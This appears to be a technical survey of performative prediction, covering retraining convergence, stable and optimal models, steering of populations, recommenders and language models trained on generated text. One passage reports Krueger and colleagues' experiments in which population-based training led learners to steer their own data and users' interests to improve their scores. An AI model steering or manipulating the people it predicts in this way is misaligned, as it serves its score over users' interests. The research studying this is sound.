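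Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. The theorem's condition held at only one of the values tested, ε = 0.01. Gradient descent also converged for small ε, though its condition never held. In a version with only two features, both adjustable, retraining at a large ε kept oscillating.

The condition was strict mainly because the guaranteed curvature was small. That curvature came only from a penalty on large parameters, which gave m = 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054. Since L was at least 2, the theorem could not cover sensitivities above about 0.027. Without the penalty, the loss on one applicant has no curvature in most directions, but the loss averaged over thousands of different applicants curves in those directions. The proof needs only the average loss to be curved, so a condition based on the average would cover more cases.

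This experiment is good evidence that the condition can be much stricter than necessary. It does not measure how sensitive real borrowers are, because Perdomo and colleagues chose both the response rule and the value of ε.

### Neural networks

Neural networks do not fit the theorem because their loss isn't convex in the parameters, and because the distance between two networks' parameters is a poor guide to how differently people will respond to them. For example, swapping two of a network's hidden units, along with their connections, changes its parameters but none of its predictions, so a borrower would have no reason to behave differently.

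Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore measure sensitivity in predictions. Writing f and f′ for the prediction functions of two models, they require

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖².

The χ² divergence on the left is the average squared relative change in the probability of each example. The right side has the average squared difference between the two models' predictions, measured on the data from before any deployment. The loss must have curvature m in the prediction rather than in the parameters, and its slope in the prediction must not exceed M. Squared error meets both requirements when predictions are bounded, whatever network produces them.

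Under these assumptions, retraining converges if √(Cε)·M/m < 1, where C limits how much deployment can change the average squared difference between any two models' predictions. The limiting predictions are unique, though different parameters may produce them. This result assumes that for any two models, the average of their predictions is also available as a model, which is generally false for networks of a fixed size. For these, the paper proves a weaker result under squared error. If 2√(Cε)·M/m < 1 and the network can closely approximate the ideal predictions, retraining ends up near the stable predictions, at a distance that shrinks with the approximation error.

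The earth mover's distance would not work here. In a counterexample from the paper, the model has a slope s between 1 and 3, and everyone in the population responds by moving to a single point, which in suitable units is also s. The loss is lowest when the prediction there is 15/4, so the new slope s′ must satisfy s′·s = 15/4. Starting from 1.5, the slope alternates between 2.5 and 1.5 forever, however small ε is. The χ² condition excludes this case because it does not allow deployment to create examples that were previously impossible.

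That restriction is strong, and it excludes the response in the simulated bank, where every applicant moves to a new point. Mofakhami and colleagues replaced that response with a rule they call Resample-if-Rejected. The bank rejects an applicant with predicted risk f(x) with probability f(x) + δ, where predictions lie between 0 and 1 − δ. Rejected applicants draw new values for their adjustable features at random from the original data. The factor for networks is then 2(1 − δ)/δ, which is below one only if δ is above about 0.67.

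They trained a network with six hidden units on the Kaggle data and report that, as predicted, retraining converged at δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9. Networks with up to 32 hidden units gave similar results. But δ is the probability of rejection for an applicant whom the model considers perfectly safe. At δ = 0.9, the model can vary the chance of rejection only between 90 and 100 per cent, so it has little influence over who changes their features. The experiment shows that retraining can converge for non-convex networks, but the guarantee covers only cases in which most applicants are rejected whatever the model predicts.

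### How much faster retraining could be

In the coin example, the model's distance from the stable model is multiplied by exactly εL/m each round, so the original rate cannot be improved without further assumptions. Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) prove this formally in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, along with a matching limit for sensitivity measured in predictions. They also remove the constant C from Mofakhami and colleagues' condition by measuring the difference between predictions on the deployed model's data.

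A faster method must use more than the latest data. Khorsandi and colleagues study retraining on a weighted mixture of the data from all earlier rounds. They prove that in the worst case, no choice of weights can multiply the distance to the stable point by less than εL/(2m) per round, which is half the factor for retraining on only the latest data. In simulations with the Resample-if-Rejected rule, training on the last two rounds instead of one nearly halved the change in loss caused by each deployment. Adding more rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, while the time and memory needed grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

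Averaging helps most when feedback makes retraining overshoot. Suppose a prediction of heads makes heads less likely, with ε = −1.1 in the coin's formula. Under ordinary retraining, the model swings from one side of the stable model to the other by growing amounts. Averaging the last two rounds makes the swings shrink by about a quarter each round.

Khorsandi and colleagues also claim that averaging two rounds guarantees convergence when the factor in their condition is as high as 1.155, which looks doubtful as a general result. Suppose a forecaster predicts heads with probability ½ + θ, where θ must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, and heads then comes up with probability ½ + 1.1θ. The factor is about 1.12, so the claim should apply. But if the last two models both have θ of at least 0.001, the next has θ of at least 0.0011. The steps between successive models grow by about 7 per cent a round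 until θ reaches the edge of its range, whereas the paper's proof requires them to shrink.

When εL/m is exactly one, Anagnostides and colleagues point to a different change that makes retraining converge. Halpern iteration mixes each refit with the starting model and gives the starting model less weight every round. With μ = 0.2 and ε = −1, ordinary retraining of the coin from θ = 0 alternates between 0.2 and 0, while Halpern iteration approaches the stable model at 0.1. When εL/m is even slightly above one, finding a stable model can be computationally hard. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that, in this case, any algorithm that learns only by deploying models and seeing the refits needs, in the worst case, a number of deployments that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

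## Predicting people and steering them

Once retraining has converged, a lender has a stable model, but another model may still have a lower performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues limit how far away that other model can be. Let K be the most the loss can change per unit change in an example. If the data have sensitivity ε and the loss has curvature m, every stable model and every optimum satisfy

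‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2εK/m.

To see why, let r be the distance between the two models. The stable model has the lowest loss on its own data, so curvature makes the optimum's loss on that data higher by at least (m/2)r². But the optimum's loss on its own data is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. Switching from the stable model's data to the optimum's must therefore cut the optimum's loss by at least (m/2)r². The data move by at most εr, which changes the loss by at most Kεr. So (m/2)r² ≤ Kεr, and dividing by r gives the bound r ≤ 2Kε/m.

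In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, let the forecaster choose θ between 0 and ½. Changing tails to heads changes the loss by 2θ, which is at most 1, so K = 1. With m = 2, the bound on the distance between the stable model and the optimum is 0.2. The actual distance is 0.083, since the stable model is 0.25 and the optimum is 0.333. A forecaster who has found the stable model therefore knows the optimum is between 0.05 and 0.45.

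The corresponding bound on the loss is much weaker. Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model's performative risk exceeds the optimum's by at most 2εK(G + εK)/m, where G is the most the loss can change per unit change in the parameters. For the coin, G = 2 and the bound is 0.44. The actual difference is 0.004, and a forecaster who always predicts 50 per cent has a loss of only 0.25.

### When the stable model is the worst one

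*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. For example, suppose a shop chooses how heavily to promote a product, from θ = 0 to θ = 1. Promotion costs θ²/2 and brings in θz, where z is customers' interest, so the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Customers come to like what they see promoted, so z = 0.75θ.

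Suppose the shop starts at θ = 0.8. Interest is then 0.6, which makes 0.6 the best level of promotion, so the shop cuts to that. Interest then falls to 0.45, and the shop cuts promotion to 0.45. Profit falls from 0.16 to 0.09 to 0.05, and as the cuts continue, both promotion and profit shrink towards zero. Full promotion would have earned 0.25. Each cut was the right response to the latest data, but the shop never accounted for how its own promotion affects demand.

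Here m = L = K = 1, so the distance bound is 1.5, which is larger than the width of the whole range of choices. Widening the range can make the loss from stopping at the stable model arbitrarily large.

The shop's performative risk is −0.25θ², which is concave even though its loss has curvature 1. With a single parameter, the second derivative of the performative risk is the sum of three parts. The first is the curvature of the loss on fixed data, which is at least m. The second comes from the interaction between the model and the data. Raising θ by one unit moves the data by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εL. This effect counts twice because θ sets both the model and the data, so it can subtract up to 2εL. The third is the curvature of a fixed model's loss as the data change. For the shop, the three parts are 1, −1.5 and 0, which add up to −0.5.

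The interaction counts only once in retraining, so retraining converges if ε < m/L. The performative risk is guaranteed to be convex only if ε ≤ m/(2L), and Miller and colleagues prove that this bound is enough if the third part is never negative. A condition they call mixture dominance ensures that it never is. Under this condition, for any fixed model, the loss on data from deploying the average of two models is no higher than the average of the losses on the data from each. The coin satisfies it because the chance of heads changes linearly with θ. A lender's data might violate it if borrowers behaved more erratically at a middling interest rate than at a high or low one.

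When feedback shifts an outcome without changing its spread, the performative risk can be convex no matter how strong the feedback is. Miller and colleagues give the example of an election in which forecasting a large margin discourages people from voting. The actual margin is some function of past polls, plus a term proportional to the forecast's parameters θ, plus noise. A linear forecast's error is then also linear in θ, so its squared error is convex in θ.

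### Searching for the optimum

A lender can calculate from its records how a small change in the parameters would affect the model's fit, but not how that change would affect the data.

Derivative-free methods estimate both effects together by trial. The lender shifts the parameters slightly in a random direction, deploys the model and records the loss. After enough trials, the lender knows roughly which direction lowers the performative risk and moves the parameters that way. This requires no model of the borrowers, but it reliably finds the optimum only if the performative risk is convex. It also needs many trials. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of examples grows with the square of the number of parameters and the inverse square of the permitted gap in loss. For ten parameters and a gap of 0.01, that is on the order of a million examples.

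Miller and colleagues propose estimating the map first. Their method assumes that each example is the sum of a random part, whose distribution is fixed, and a shift proportional to the model's parameters. The lender deploys many randomly chosen models, records one example from each and estimates the shift by regression. It then deploys the model with all parameters at zero to collect unshifted examples. With these, it can simulate the data for any model and minimize the performative risk on a computer. The number of examples needed grows only in proportion to the number of parameters and the inverse of the gap, so the same problem needs about a thousand.

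Both methods were tested on the simulated bank from the original paper on performative prediction. The two-stage method converged after a few thousand examples, while the derivative-free method had not fully converged after a million. When applicants responded very strongly (ε = 100), the two-stage method was only slightly less accurate, but the derivative-free method never reached useful accuracy despite extensive tuning. The comparison favours the two-stage method because the simulated applicants respond in exactly the linear way it assumes.

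At ε = 0.0001, both methods also beat retraining by gradient steps. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that stable models do worse, but the gradient steps had probably not reached the stable model. Changing an applicant's features by one unit changes the logistic loss by at most the length of the parameter vector. If the loss had the same curvature as in the original simulation, about 0.054, the distance bound would put the stable model and the optimum less than half a per cent of the optimum's length apart.

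If the estimated map is wrong, aiming for the optimum can give a worse result than simply retraining. Suppose the coin's forecaster knows that μ = 0.2 but must estimate the feedback, which is really 0.2. An estimate of 0.25 leads to θ = 0.4 and a performative risk of 0.186, slightly better than the stable model's 0.1875. An estimate of 0.3 leads to θ = 0.5 and a risk of 0.2, which is worse than the stable model that retraining would have reached.

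Bandit methods, which balance trying new options against using the best one so far, do not need a convex risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe one by Jagadeesan and colleagues (2022) that uses the whole dataset each deployment yields. The lender can calculate any other model's loss on that dataset, and the model's performative risk differs from that loss by at most Kε times its distance from the deployed model. For the coin, data from θ = 0.25 rule out everything below 0.05 and above 0.45, as the distance bound does. Deploying θ = 0.35 next would rule out everything above 0.39.

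To do this, the lender needs a reliable upper limit on ε, and it must still deploy models across the remaining range, which can take a very long time. If the problem has ten effective dimensions, halving the guaranteed upper bound on average excess loss takes about 4,000 times as many deployments.

Plug-in methods generalize the two-stage approach to any assumed form of the map. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, Lin and Zrnic (2024) show that the excess loss has two parts. One comes from assuming the wrong form and remains however much data is collected. The other comes from sampling and shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples. An approximate map can therefore beat a bandit method when data are scarce.

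All of these methods deploy models on people to learn how they react. The two-stage method burdens people most, since a credit model with random parameters could charge careful borrowers high rates and risky ones low rates. A gentler option is to record each prediction and use it, along with the person's features, to predict the outcome. But if the prediction is a smooth, fixed function of the features, researchers cannot use the records to separate the prediction's effect from that of the features. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that adding some randomness to the predictions solves this, and that limiting predictions to a few levels, such as interest-rate bands, can also work.

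### Where the optimum's advantage comes from

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide the performative risk of a new model into two parts. The first is its loss on the current data, which a lender reduces by learning. The second is the change in its loss when deployment changes the data, which they call steering. In the coin example, the optimum would have a loss of 0.1944 on the stable model's data, higher than the stable model's 0.1875. Deploying the optimum changes the coin and lowers the optimum's loss to 0.1833. Steering therefore lowers the loss by 0.0111, more than the 0.0069 that the poorer fit adds.

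The new coin is easier to predict because it is less random. For a yes-or-no outcome, let θ be the forecast and p the actual probability, both measured as the distance from 50 per cent. Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, write the expected squared loss as

(θ − p)² + (¼ − p²).

The first term is the forecast's error, and the second is the randomness of the outcome, which is highest at 50 per cent. With the stable model, θ and p are both 0.25, so the error is zero and the randomness is 0.1875. With the optimum, θ is 0.167 and p is 0.233, so the error rises to 0.0044 but the randomness falls to 0.1789.

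This advantage would disappear if the forecast could not change how random the outcome is. Suppose the outcome has mean (μ + εθ)X and noise of a fixed size. The loss then depends on θ only through the squared gap between θ and μ + εθ. The stable model makes that gap zero, so it is also optimal.

The optimum can also have a lower loss than the stable model when a model cannot represent its own effect. Miller and colleagues ran a regression in which deployment shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount and the model has no constant term. For example, suppose the outcome is x + θ plus noise, x has mean 0 and variance 1, and the model predicts θx. Every refit gives θ = 1. Ignoring the noise, the loss is (1 − θ)² + θ², which is 1 at the stable model and 0.5 at the optimum, θ = ½. The optimum has a lower loss because it shifts outcomes less.

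Tsoy and colleagues ask what minimizing performative risk does to the population. In their model, s is the value p would have without any influence from the forecast, and b is the feedback strength. The response is

p = bθ + (1 − |b|)s.

When b is below ½, the loss is lowest at θ = (1 − |b|)s/(1 − 2b). If this corresponds to a probability below 0 or above 100 per cent, the best forecast is 0 or 100 per cent. When b is at least ½, the best forecast is always 0 or 100 per cent. The table gives the results for an event that would have a 75 per cent chance if the forecast did not influence it.

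| Feedback b | Stable forecast and outcome | Optimal forecast | Outcome under the optimal forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| 0.4 | 75% | 100% | 85% |
| −0.4 | 60.7% | 58.3% | 61.7% |

When forecasts are self-fulfilling, the optimal forecast is exaggerated and pushes the outcome away from 75 per cent, while the stable forecast leaves it there. When forecasts are self-defeating, the optimal forecast keeps the outcome slightly closer to 75 per cent than the stable one does. So minimizing performative risk does not always change people more than retraining does. But when forecasts are strongly self-defeating and are updated faster than people can adapt, the forecasts that minimize long-run loss swing between extremes.

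Tsoy and colleagues apply the model to a company that estimates how well its own drug works. A placebo effect makes the estimate partly self-fulfilling, so the company would minimize its performative risk by overstating an effective drug's benefits. More patients would recover, but doctors would find it harder to identify the best drug on the market. In their traffic example, a biased forecast sends some drivers down the slower road.

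These results come from a model with one yes-or-no variable and a linear response. The preference for predictable outcomes should extend beyond this model, since similar decompositions exist for many losses. In an extreme example from Miller and colleagues, the outcome is random, with an average proportional to θ and a spread that grows with that average. Every value of θ is stable, because every forecast is right on average. The optimum is θ = 0, which makes every outcome zero.

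### Which training methods learned to steer

Tsoy and colleagues assume that someone is trying to minimize performative risk. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a system could learn to steer when its designers intended it only to predict. They call an incentive present if some behaviour would improve the score, and hidden if the training method would not lead the learner to adopt that behaviour. Their experiments tested which training methods keep the incentive to change the data hidden.

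In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent passed the test by not learning to exploit this, since each update uses only the current loss and the benefit comes later.

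Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The learners now often predicted more than 0.5, especially in large populations with frequent copying, even though the loss function had not changed. A learner that happened to predict more than 0.5 got easier data, scored better and was more likely to have its parameters copied.

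In the second test, an agent chooses between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowers its current reward by ½ and raises its next one by 1. With discount γ = 0, training should count only the current reward, so the agent should always defect. It did so under REINFORCE, a method that makes rewarded actions more likely. Adding population-based training led agents to start cooperating, and so did adding a second REINFORCE learner that adjusted the parameters to raise the total reward over several steps.

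Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the better one, failed in three of five runs without any outer layer of training, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. The agent tends to repeat its last action, so it mostly sees cooperation following cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection following defection, with a reward of −½. It therefore rates cooperation higher, although defecting would always give a higher immediate reward.

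Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender, in which showing an article makes users more interested in its topic and changes how often different kinds of user return. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. At equal accuracy, population-based training produced more change only when accuracy was above 60 per cent. The simulation shows that the choice of training method can affect how much a recommender changes its users, but it is weak evidence about real platforms because they built the users' responses into it.

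Context swapping moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it does not benefit from the changes it caused. This remedy mostly worked in the two small tests but failed in the recommender.

Ordinary retraining treats the latest data as given and so leads towards a stable model. But when a company deploys several candidate models and keeps the one with the lowest loss on the users it was deployed to, it is comparing performative risks. Doing this repeatedly is a crude derivative-free search for the performative optimum, whether or not anyone intends to steer users.

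### The case for stability and the reply

Stability has an obvious appeal for anyone worried about manipulation, because retraining gives a model no credit for making people easier to predict.

An institution's influence over people limits how much it can gain by steering them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner measure this influence as performative power, the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by changing its algorithm. The excess loss of a model fitted to current data is at most a constant times this power. A small lender among many therefore has little to gain from steering, while a dominant platform may have a lot.

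The reply is that a stable model still changes people. In the coin example, heads comes up 75 per cent of the time under the stable model, compared with 70 per cent if the forecaster always predicted 50 per cent. Tsoy and colleagues' formula gives this stable forecast a shift of zero, because it treats 75 per cent as the outcome without influence. Data from the stable model cannot show which baseline is right. Where there are several stable models, as with the payment app, retraining can converge to one that nobody chose.

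Krueger and colleagues make a related distinction between systems with no incentive to change people's preferences and systems with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first kind, because they do not want a system to resist changes that come from good arguments or evidence. But a system with no incentive either way can still change people by accident, and ordinary retraining would then fit the next model to the people it had changed.

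The performatively optimal model reflects a deliberate choice about people only if the loss measures something they care about. Miller and colleagues note that in lending or elections the loss has to balance accuracy against a model's other effects. If a school district predicts which pupils will not graduate and minimizes only prediction error, the performatively optimal model could be one whose warnings help nobody.

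## Retraining when the model's influence is strong, slow or mixed with outside change

On a video platform, a video's prominence can affect how long people watch it more than its quality does. Viewers may also take months to adjust to a new ranking, and holidays or news events change what they watch whatever the model predicts. The basic convergence theorem requires feedback that is weak relative to the loss's curvature and assumes that people respond immediately and only to the current model.

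### A signal that the model cannot change

Hardt deals with strong feedback by assuming that part of each outcome does not depend on the model. Let X be a video and Y the number of minutes a visitor spends watching it. After the platform deploys a model that predicts h(X) minutes, the average watch time is

E[Y | X] = a·f*(X) + b·h(X).

Predictions do not affect the stable signal f*(X), which could be the video's quality, measured here in minutes. The positive number a is the weight of the stable signal, and the feedback strength b is how strongly watch time responds to the prediction. Here b is positive because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. For a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto the recommended road, b would be negative.

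Suppose the platform refits its model by minimizing squared error. For any one video, the best prediction is that video's average watch time, so each round of retraining gives

f_{t+1} = a·f* + b·f_t.

Deployment also changes which videos people see, but this does not alter the update. If one video gets a thousand times as many views as before, it counts a thousand times as much in the total loss, but its best prediction is still its own average. This argument holds only if the model is flexible enough to fit every video's average and every video keeps getting some views, because a platform that stops showing a video collects no data to correct the prediction for it.

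A stable model satisfies f = a·f* + b·f, so f = a·f*/(1 − b) if b is not 1. Subtracting this equation from the update shows that each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by b, so retraining converges if b lies between −1 and 1.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the stable model is f* itself, although the model's prediction has nine times the weight of quality. Take a video with f* = 10 minutes and a first prediction of 0. People watch it for 1 minute, so the next prediction is 1, followed by 1.9 and 2.71. The error takes 44 rounds to fall to 1 per cent of its initial size, or nearly four years of monthly retraining. During that time, the measured error is smaller than the distance from the stable value. When the platform predicts 5 minutes, people watch for 5.5, so the measured error is half a minute although the prediction is 5 minutes too low.

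The stable model equals f* only when a + b = 1. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.8 it predicts half of f*, and with b = 0.95 it predicts twice f*. The ranking of the videos is the same in every case, so Hardt describes retraining as finding the direction of the stable signal but not its size.

Hardt contrasts these results with earlier theories, which he says apply mainly to small effects. At b = 0.9 the two differ less than this suggests, because in the coin example b is the sensitivity ε and m = L, so the older condition also allows any feedback strength below 1. At this strength, his argument also allows deployment to change which videos people see in any way, provided that no video disappears, whereas the older condition counts all such changes towards ε.

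### Feedback strength above one

If b = 1.5, the predictions for the same video go from 0 to 1, 2.5 and 4.75, and they keep growing. Hardt controls this growth by adding a penalty δf(X)² to the squared error. The best prediction for each video is then its average watch time divided by 1 + δ, which gives

f_{t+1} = (a·f* + b·f_t)/(1 + δ).

The stable point of this procedure is a·f*/(1 + δ − b), and retraining converges to it from any starting model if and only if |b| < 1 + δ. With b = 1.5 and δ = 1, the prediction for the video settles at 2 minutes, but people watch it for 4, because watch time at the stable point is 1 + δ times the prediction. The penalized model therefore underestimates every video's watch time by the same factor, which does no harm if the platform only uses the model to rank videos.

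As with the coin, a penalty also speeds up retraining that would converge without it. With b = 0.9 and δ = 1.8, cutting the error to 1 per cent takes 5 rounds instead of 44. But the penalty lowers predictions, and the platform displays videos with lower predictions less prominently. At the new stable point, the platform predicts about half a minute for a 10-minute video, and people watch it for 1.5 minutes. Without the penalty, they would eventually watch all 10. If every video loses watch time in this way, retraining converges faster but the platform ends up with a smaller audience.

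A platform that only needs a ranking can instead rescale its predictions after every refit. It deploys z_t = f_t/‖f_t‖, where ‖f_t‖ is the root mean square of the predictions over a fixed collection of videos. The next refit is a·f* + b·z_t. Each round adds the same amount of the stable signal, and rescaling stops the older part of the prediction from growing. Hardt measures progress by the angle φ_t between the predictions and f*, treating both as vectors with one entry per video, and proves for any b of at least zero that

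tan(φ_t/2) ≤ (b/(a + b))^t · tan(φ_0/2).

The predictions converge to the right ranking from any start except one exactly opposite to f*. Strong feedback only slows convergence. With a = 0.1 and b = 10, the right-hand side takes 463 rounds to fall to 1 per cent of its initial value. The result does not extend to negative b. With a = 0.1 and b = −0.5, a platform that starts with the correct ranking gets the reverse ranking after one round and the correct ranking after two.

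### Estimating the feedback from two rounds

A platform can also use the formula to skip most of the rounds. In the example with b = 0.9, the first three predictions for the 10-minute video were 0, 1 and 1.9. The prediction rose by 1 and then by 0.9, and dividing the second change by the first gives b. The platform can then calculate a·f* as 1.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 1 and the stable prediction as 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With many videos, Hardt gets b by regressing the second set of changes on the first, and he multiplies the result by 1 + δ if there is a penalty. The method needs no experimental deployments, since the platform would have deployed these models anyway.

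Hardt proves this for exact averages. An estimate of b from real samples will contain some error, and near b = 1 a small error greatly changes the stable prediction. An estimate of 0.88 would put the stable prediction at 8.3 minutes, 0.92 would put it at 12.5 minutes, and 1.01 would put it at minus 100 minutes.

When b really is above 1, the stable model is the wrong target for a platform that ranks videos. With a = 0.1 and b = 1.5, the formula a·f*/(1 − b) gives −2 minutes for a 10-minute video and −4 for a 20-minute one, so the better video ranks lower. This model meets the definition of performative stability, but watch time can't be negative, and the linear formula would stop holding long before that. The penalized model ranks the two videos correctly.

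### Clicks and other yes-or-no outcomes

Click models naturally predict the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a click. Suppose the actual log-odds are a·f*(X) + b·h(X) after the platform deploys predicted log-odds h(X). Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the observed outcome, is lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the actual one. Retraining therefore gives f_{t+1} = a·f* + b·f_t again, now in log-odds. The Bradley-Terry model is also logistic, so the same recursion can describe preferences that earlier reward models helped shape.

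Suppose a = 0.1, b = 0.9, a video's stable signal corresponds to a click probability of 75 per cent, and the first prediction is 50 per cent. The prediction reaches 64 per cent after seven rounds and converges to 75 per cent.

Hardt extends the result to outcomes with several categories and to some other response curves, as long as the loss matches the curve and the feedback is linear on the scale the loss uses. The payment app, whose success depends on its own forecast, does not meet the second condition, because the log-odds of its success rise linearly with the published probability, not with the published log-odds. Measured in log-odds, b is 2 for a forecast of 50 per cent and about 0.17 near the outer stable forecasts of 2 and 98 per cent, so retraining moves away from the middle forecast and towards an outer one.

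### Unequal feedback

The ranking result depends on b being the same for every video. If b(X) differs between videos, Hardt shows that the stable prediction for each is a·f*(X)/(1 − b(X)), which is no longer proportional to f*. For example, if a = 0.1, a documentary with f* = 10 and b = 0.8 has a stable prediction of 5 minutes, while a prank video with f* = 6 and b = 0.9 has one of 6 minutes. The prank video's b might be higher because people rarely search for pranks and mostly watch whatever the home page offers. Retraining converges to predictions that are correct on average, but they rank the prank video above the documentary, which has the higher f*.

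A penalty helps by changing the predictions to 1/(0.2 + δ) and 0.6/(0.1 + δ), which puts the documentary ahead once δ is above 0.05. As δ grows, the ranking approaches that of a·f*. This matches the quality ranking only if a is the same for every video, and Hardt points out that the platform can identify only the product of a and f* from the data. The platform can also estimate b separately for each video from two rounds of changes, if the video's prediction changed in the first round.

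The prediction for one video can also affect another's watch time. Suppose each video's watch time rises by 0.5 minutes for each minute the platform predicts for it, and falls by 0.3 for each minute the platform predicts for a rival competing for the same place on the page. If a·f* is 1 minute for one video and 0.8 for the other, the stable predictions are about 1.6 and 0.6, so a 25 per cent advantage in quality becomes a 160 per cent advantage in viewing. Hardt's general version replaces b with a matrix B that includes these cross-effects, and retraining converges from any starting point if all of B's eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value.

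Rescaling has a similar weakness. If feedback has strength 0.9 for predictions that track quality but 1.2 for predictions that track how shocking a thumbnail is, and a = 0.1, each refit keeps the quality part of a nearly correct model about the same size but multiplies the thumbnail part by 1.2. The model relies more and more on thumbnails, although they are not part of the stable signal. Hardt's guarantee for this case requires the feedback in every other direction to be weaker than a + b.

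### Language models trained on their own output

Developers train language models to predict the next word of a text, and more and more of the available text comes from earlier language models. Hardt treats this as the same loop. Let P*(word | context) be the distribution of next words in high-quality reference data, which no deployed model produced or influenced. Suppose that each training set takes a share 1 − λ from fresh reference data and a share λ from the latest model. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model reproduces the mixture it trains on, so

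P_{t+1} = (1 − λ)·P* + λ·P_t.

This is the recursion for watch time with a = 1 − λ and b = λ. Each round multiplies the difference from P* by λ, so with 10 per cent fresh data (λ = 0.9), reducing that difference to a tenth takes about 22 rounds.

The fresh share can shrink over time, but not too fast. With fresh shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its initial value, which goes to zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error falls only towards half its initial value. The error goes to zero only if the fresh shares add up to infinity, or if some round uses only fresh data.

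Most developers keep old data. In Hardt's second version, each round adds fresh reference data and new synthetic data to a pool that retains everything. The current model already matches the pool, so adding its output only enlarges the pool and dilutes the fresh data. After t rounds of equal additions with 10 per cent fresh data, the newest fresh data make up about 0.1/t of the pool, and the error falls like t^(−0.1). Each tenfold cut in the error needs 10 billion times as many rounds as the one before it. The table assumes 10 per cent fresh data and an initial pool as large as one round's additions.

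| Rounds | Error left, training on fresh data and latest model only | Error left, keeping all past data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 81% |
| 22 | 10% | 76% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 66% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 52% |

If the initial pool consists entirely of reference data, the error starts at zero and stays there, so the slow rate matters only when the first model is wrong.

These calculations assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round, so a model trained only on its own output never changes. Real training sets are finite, so a rare phrase can be missing from one model's output and disappear from the next model. Hardt cites several studies in which repeated training on generated text degraded the model. His recursion leaves out sampling error, which could cause this degradation.

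### Retraining on the whole history

Keeping old data slows the video platform down in the same way. Suppose a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, and the platform fits each new model to the outcomes of all earlier rounds, weighted equally. If its prediction for the 10-minute video starts at 0, it reaches only 5.3 minutes after 1,000 rounds.

Yet whole-history retraining is the procedure that Farina and Perdomo prove stable under feedback of any strength, if the forecaster randomizes among all the models it has produced. For a loss with curvature m whose value changes by at most G per unit change in the parameters, they show that no single model would have had an expected loss on the mixture's data lower by more than

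G²(log T + 1)/(2mT)

after T rounds. One example per round is enough, and the bound does not grow exponentially with the number of features, as the sample sizes in the original analysis of retraining did.

Both results are correct, but they measure different things. In the video example, the best single prediction in hindsight would have lowered the average squared error over 1,000 rounds by only about 0.004 squared minutes. The outcomes mostly followed the predictions, so the data contain little evidence against them. A mixture can therefore be almost perfectly stable while every model in it is far from the stable model. Using the whole history helps when retraining on only the latest data would overshoot or alternate forever, as it does when an institution acts on a cutoff.

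Farina and Perdomo also extend their theorem to cases where the data depend on every model deployed so far, and to cases where several firms' models affect the same population, as with competing navigation services.

### Populations that respond slowly or remember

A loan applicant may need months to build the credit history that a new model rewards. The distribution map D(θ) is stateless, so it cannot represent this. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace it with a transition map, which takes the previous distribution d and the current model θ and gives the next distribution:

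d_t = Tr(d_{t−1}; θ_t).

Stability then has to describe the population as well as the model. Brown and colleagues call a distribution and a model a stable pair if the distribution no longer changes while the model stays deployed and no other model has a lower loss on that distribution. A bank whose model is the best fit to this month's data may not have a stable pair yet, because applicants may still be adjusting to the model.

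In one of their examples, a fixed share q of the population responds to the current model each round and the rest stay as they were, so d_t = (1 − q)·d_{t−1} + q·D(θ_t). If the bank keeps one model θ in place, the distribution settles at D(θ), so the stable model is the same as without memory, but retraining approaches it at a different speed. On the video platform with b = 0.9, the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − q(1 − b) per round. If q is a quarter, cutting the error to 1 per cent takes 182 rounds instead of 44. A slow response helps when feedback is strongly self-defeating. With b = −1.1, retraining diverges if everyone responds at once, but if a quarter respond each round, the error falls by more than half per round.

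Memory can also amplify a model's effect. In another example from the paper, the outcome in each round is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome and θ the current prediction, and the loss is squared error. Each refit sets θ to the latest outcome, so the next prediction is 1 + 2εθ. With ε = 0.6, predictions starting at 1 go to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and keep growing without limit. Without the term for the previous outcome, they would converge to 2.5.

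Raising the prediction by one unit and holding it there explains why. The outcome rises by 0.6 in the first round, by a further 0.36 in the next because the previous outcome was higher, then by 0.216, and so on, for a total of 1.5. In general the long-run effect is ε/(1 − ε). Putting this in place of ε in the original condition, ε < m/L, gives

ε < m/(m + L),

which is the condition under which Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable pair. Here ε bounds the response to the previous distribution as well as to the model. For squared error in one dimension the limit is ½ instead of 1, and the example shows that exceeding it can make retraining fail.

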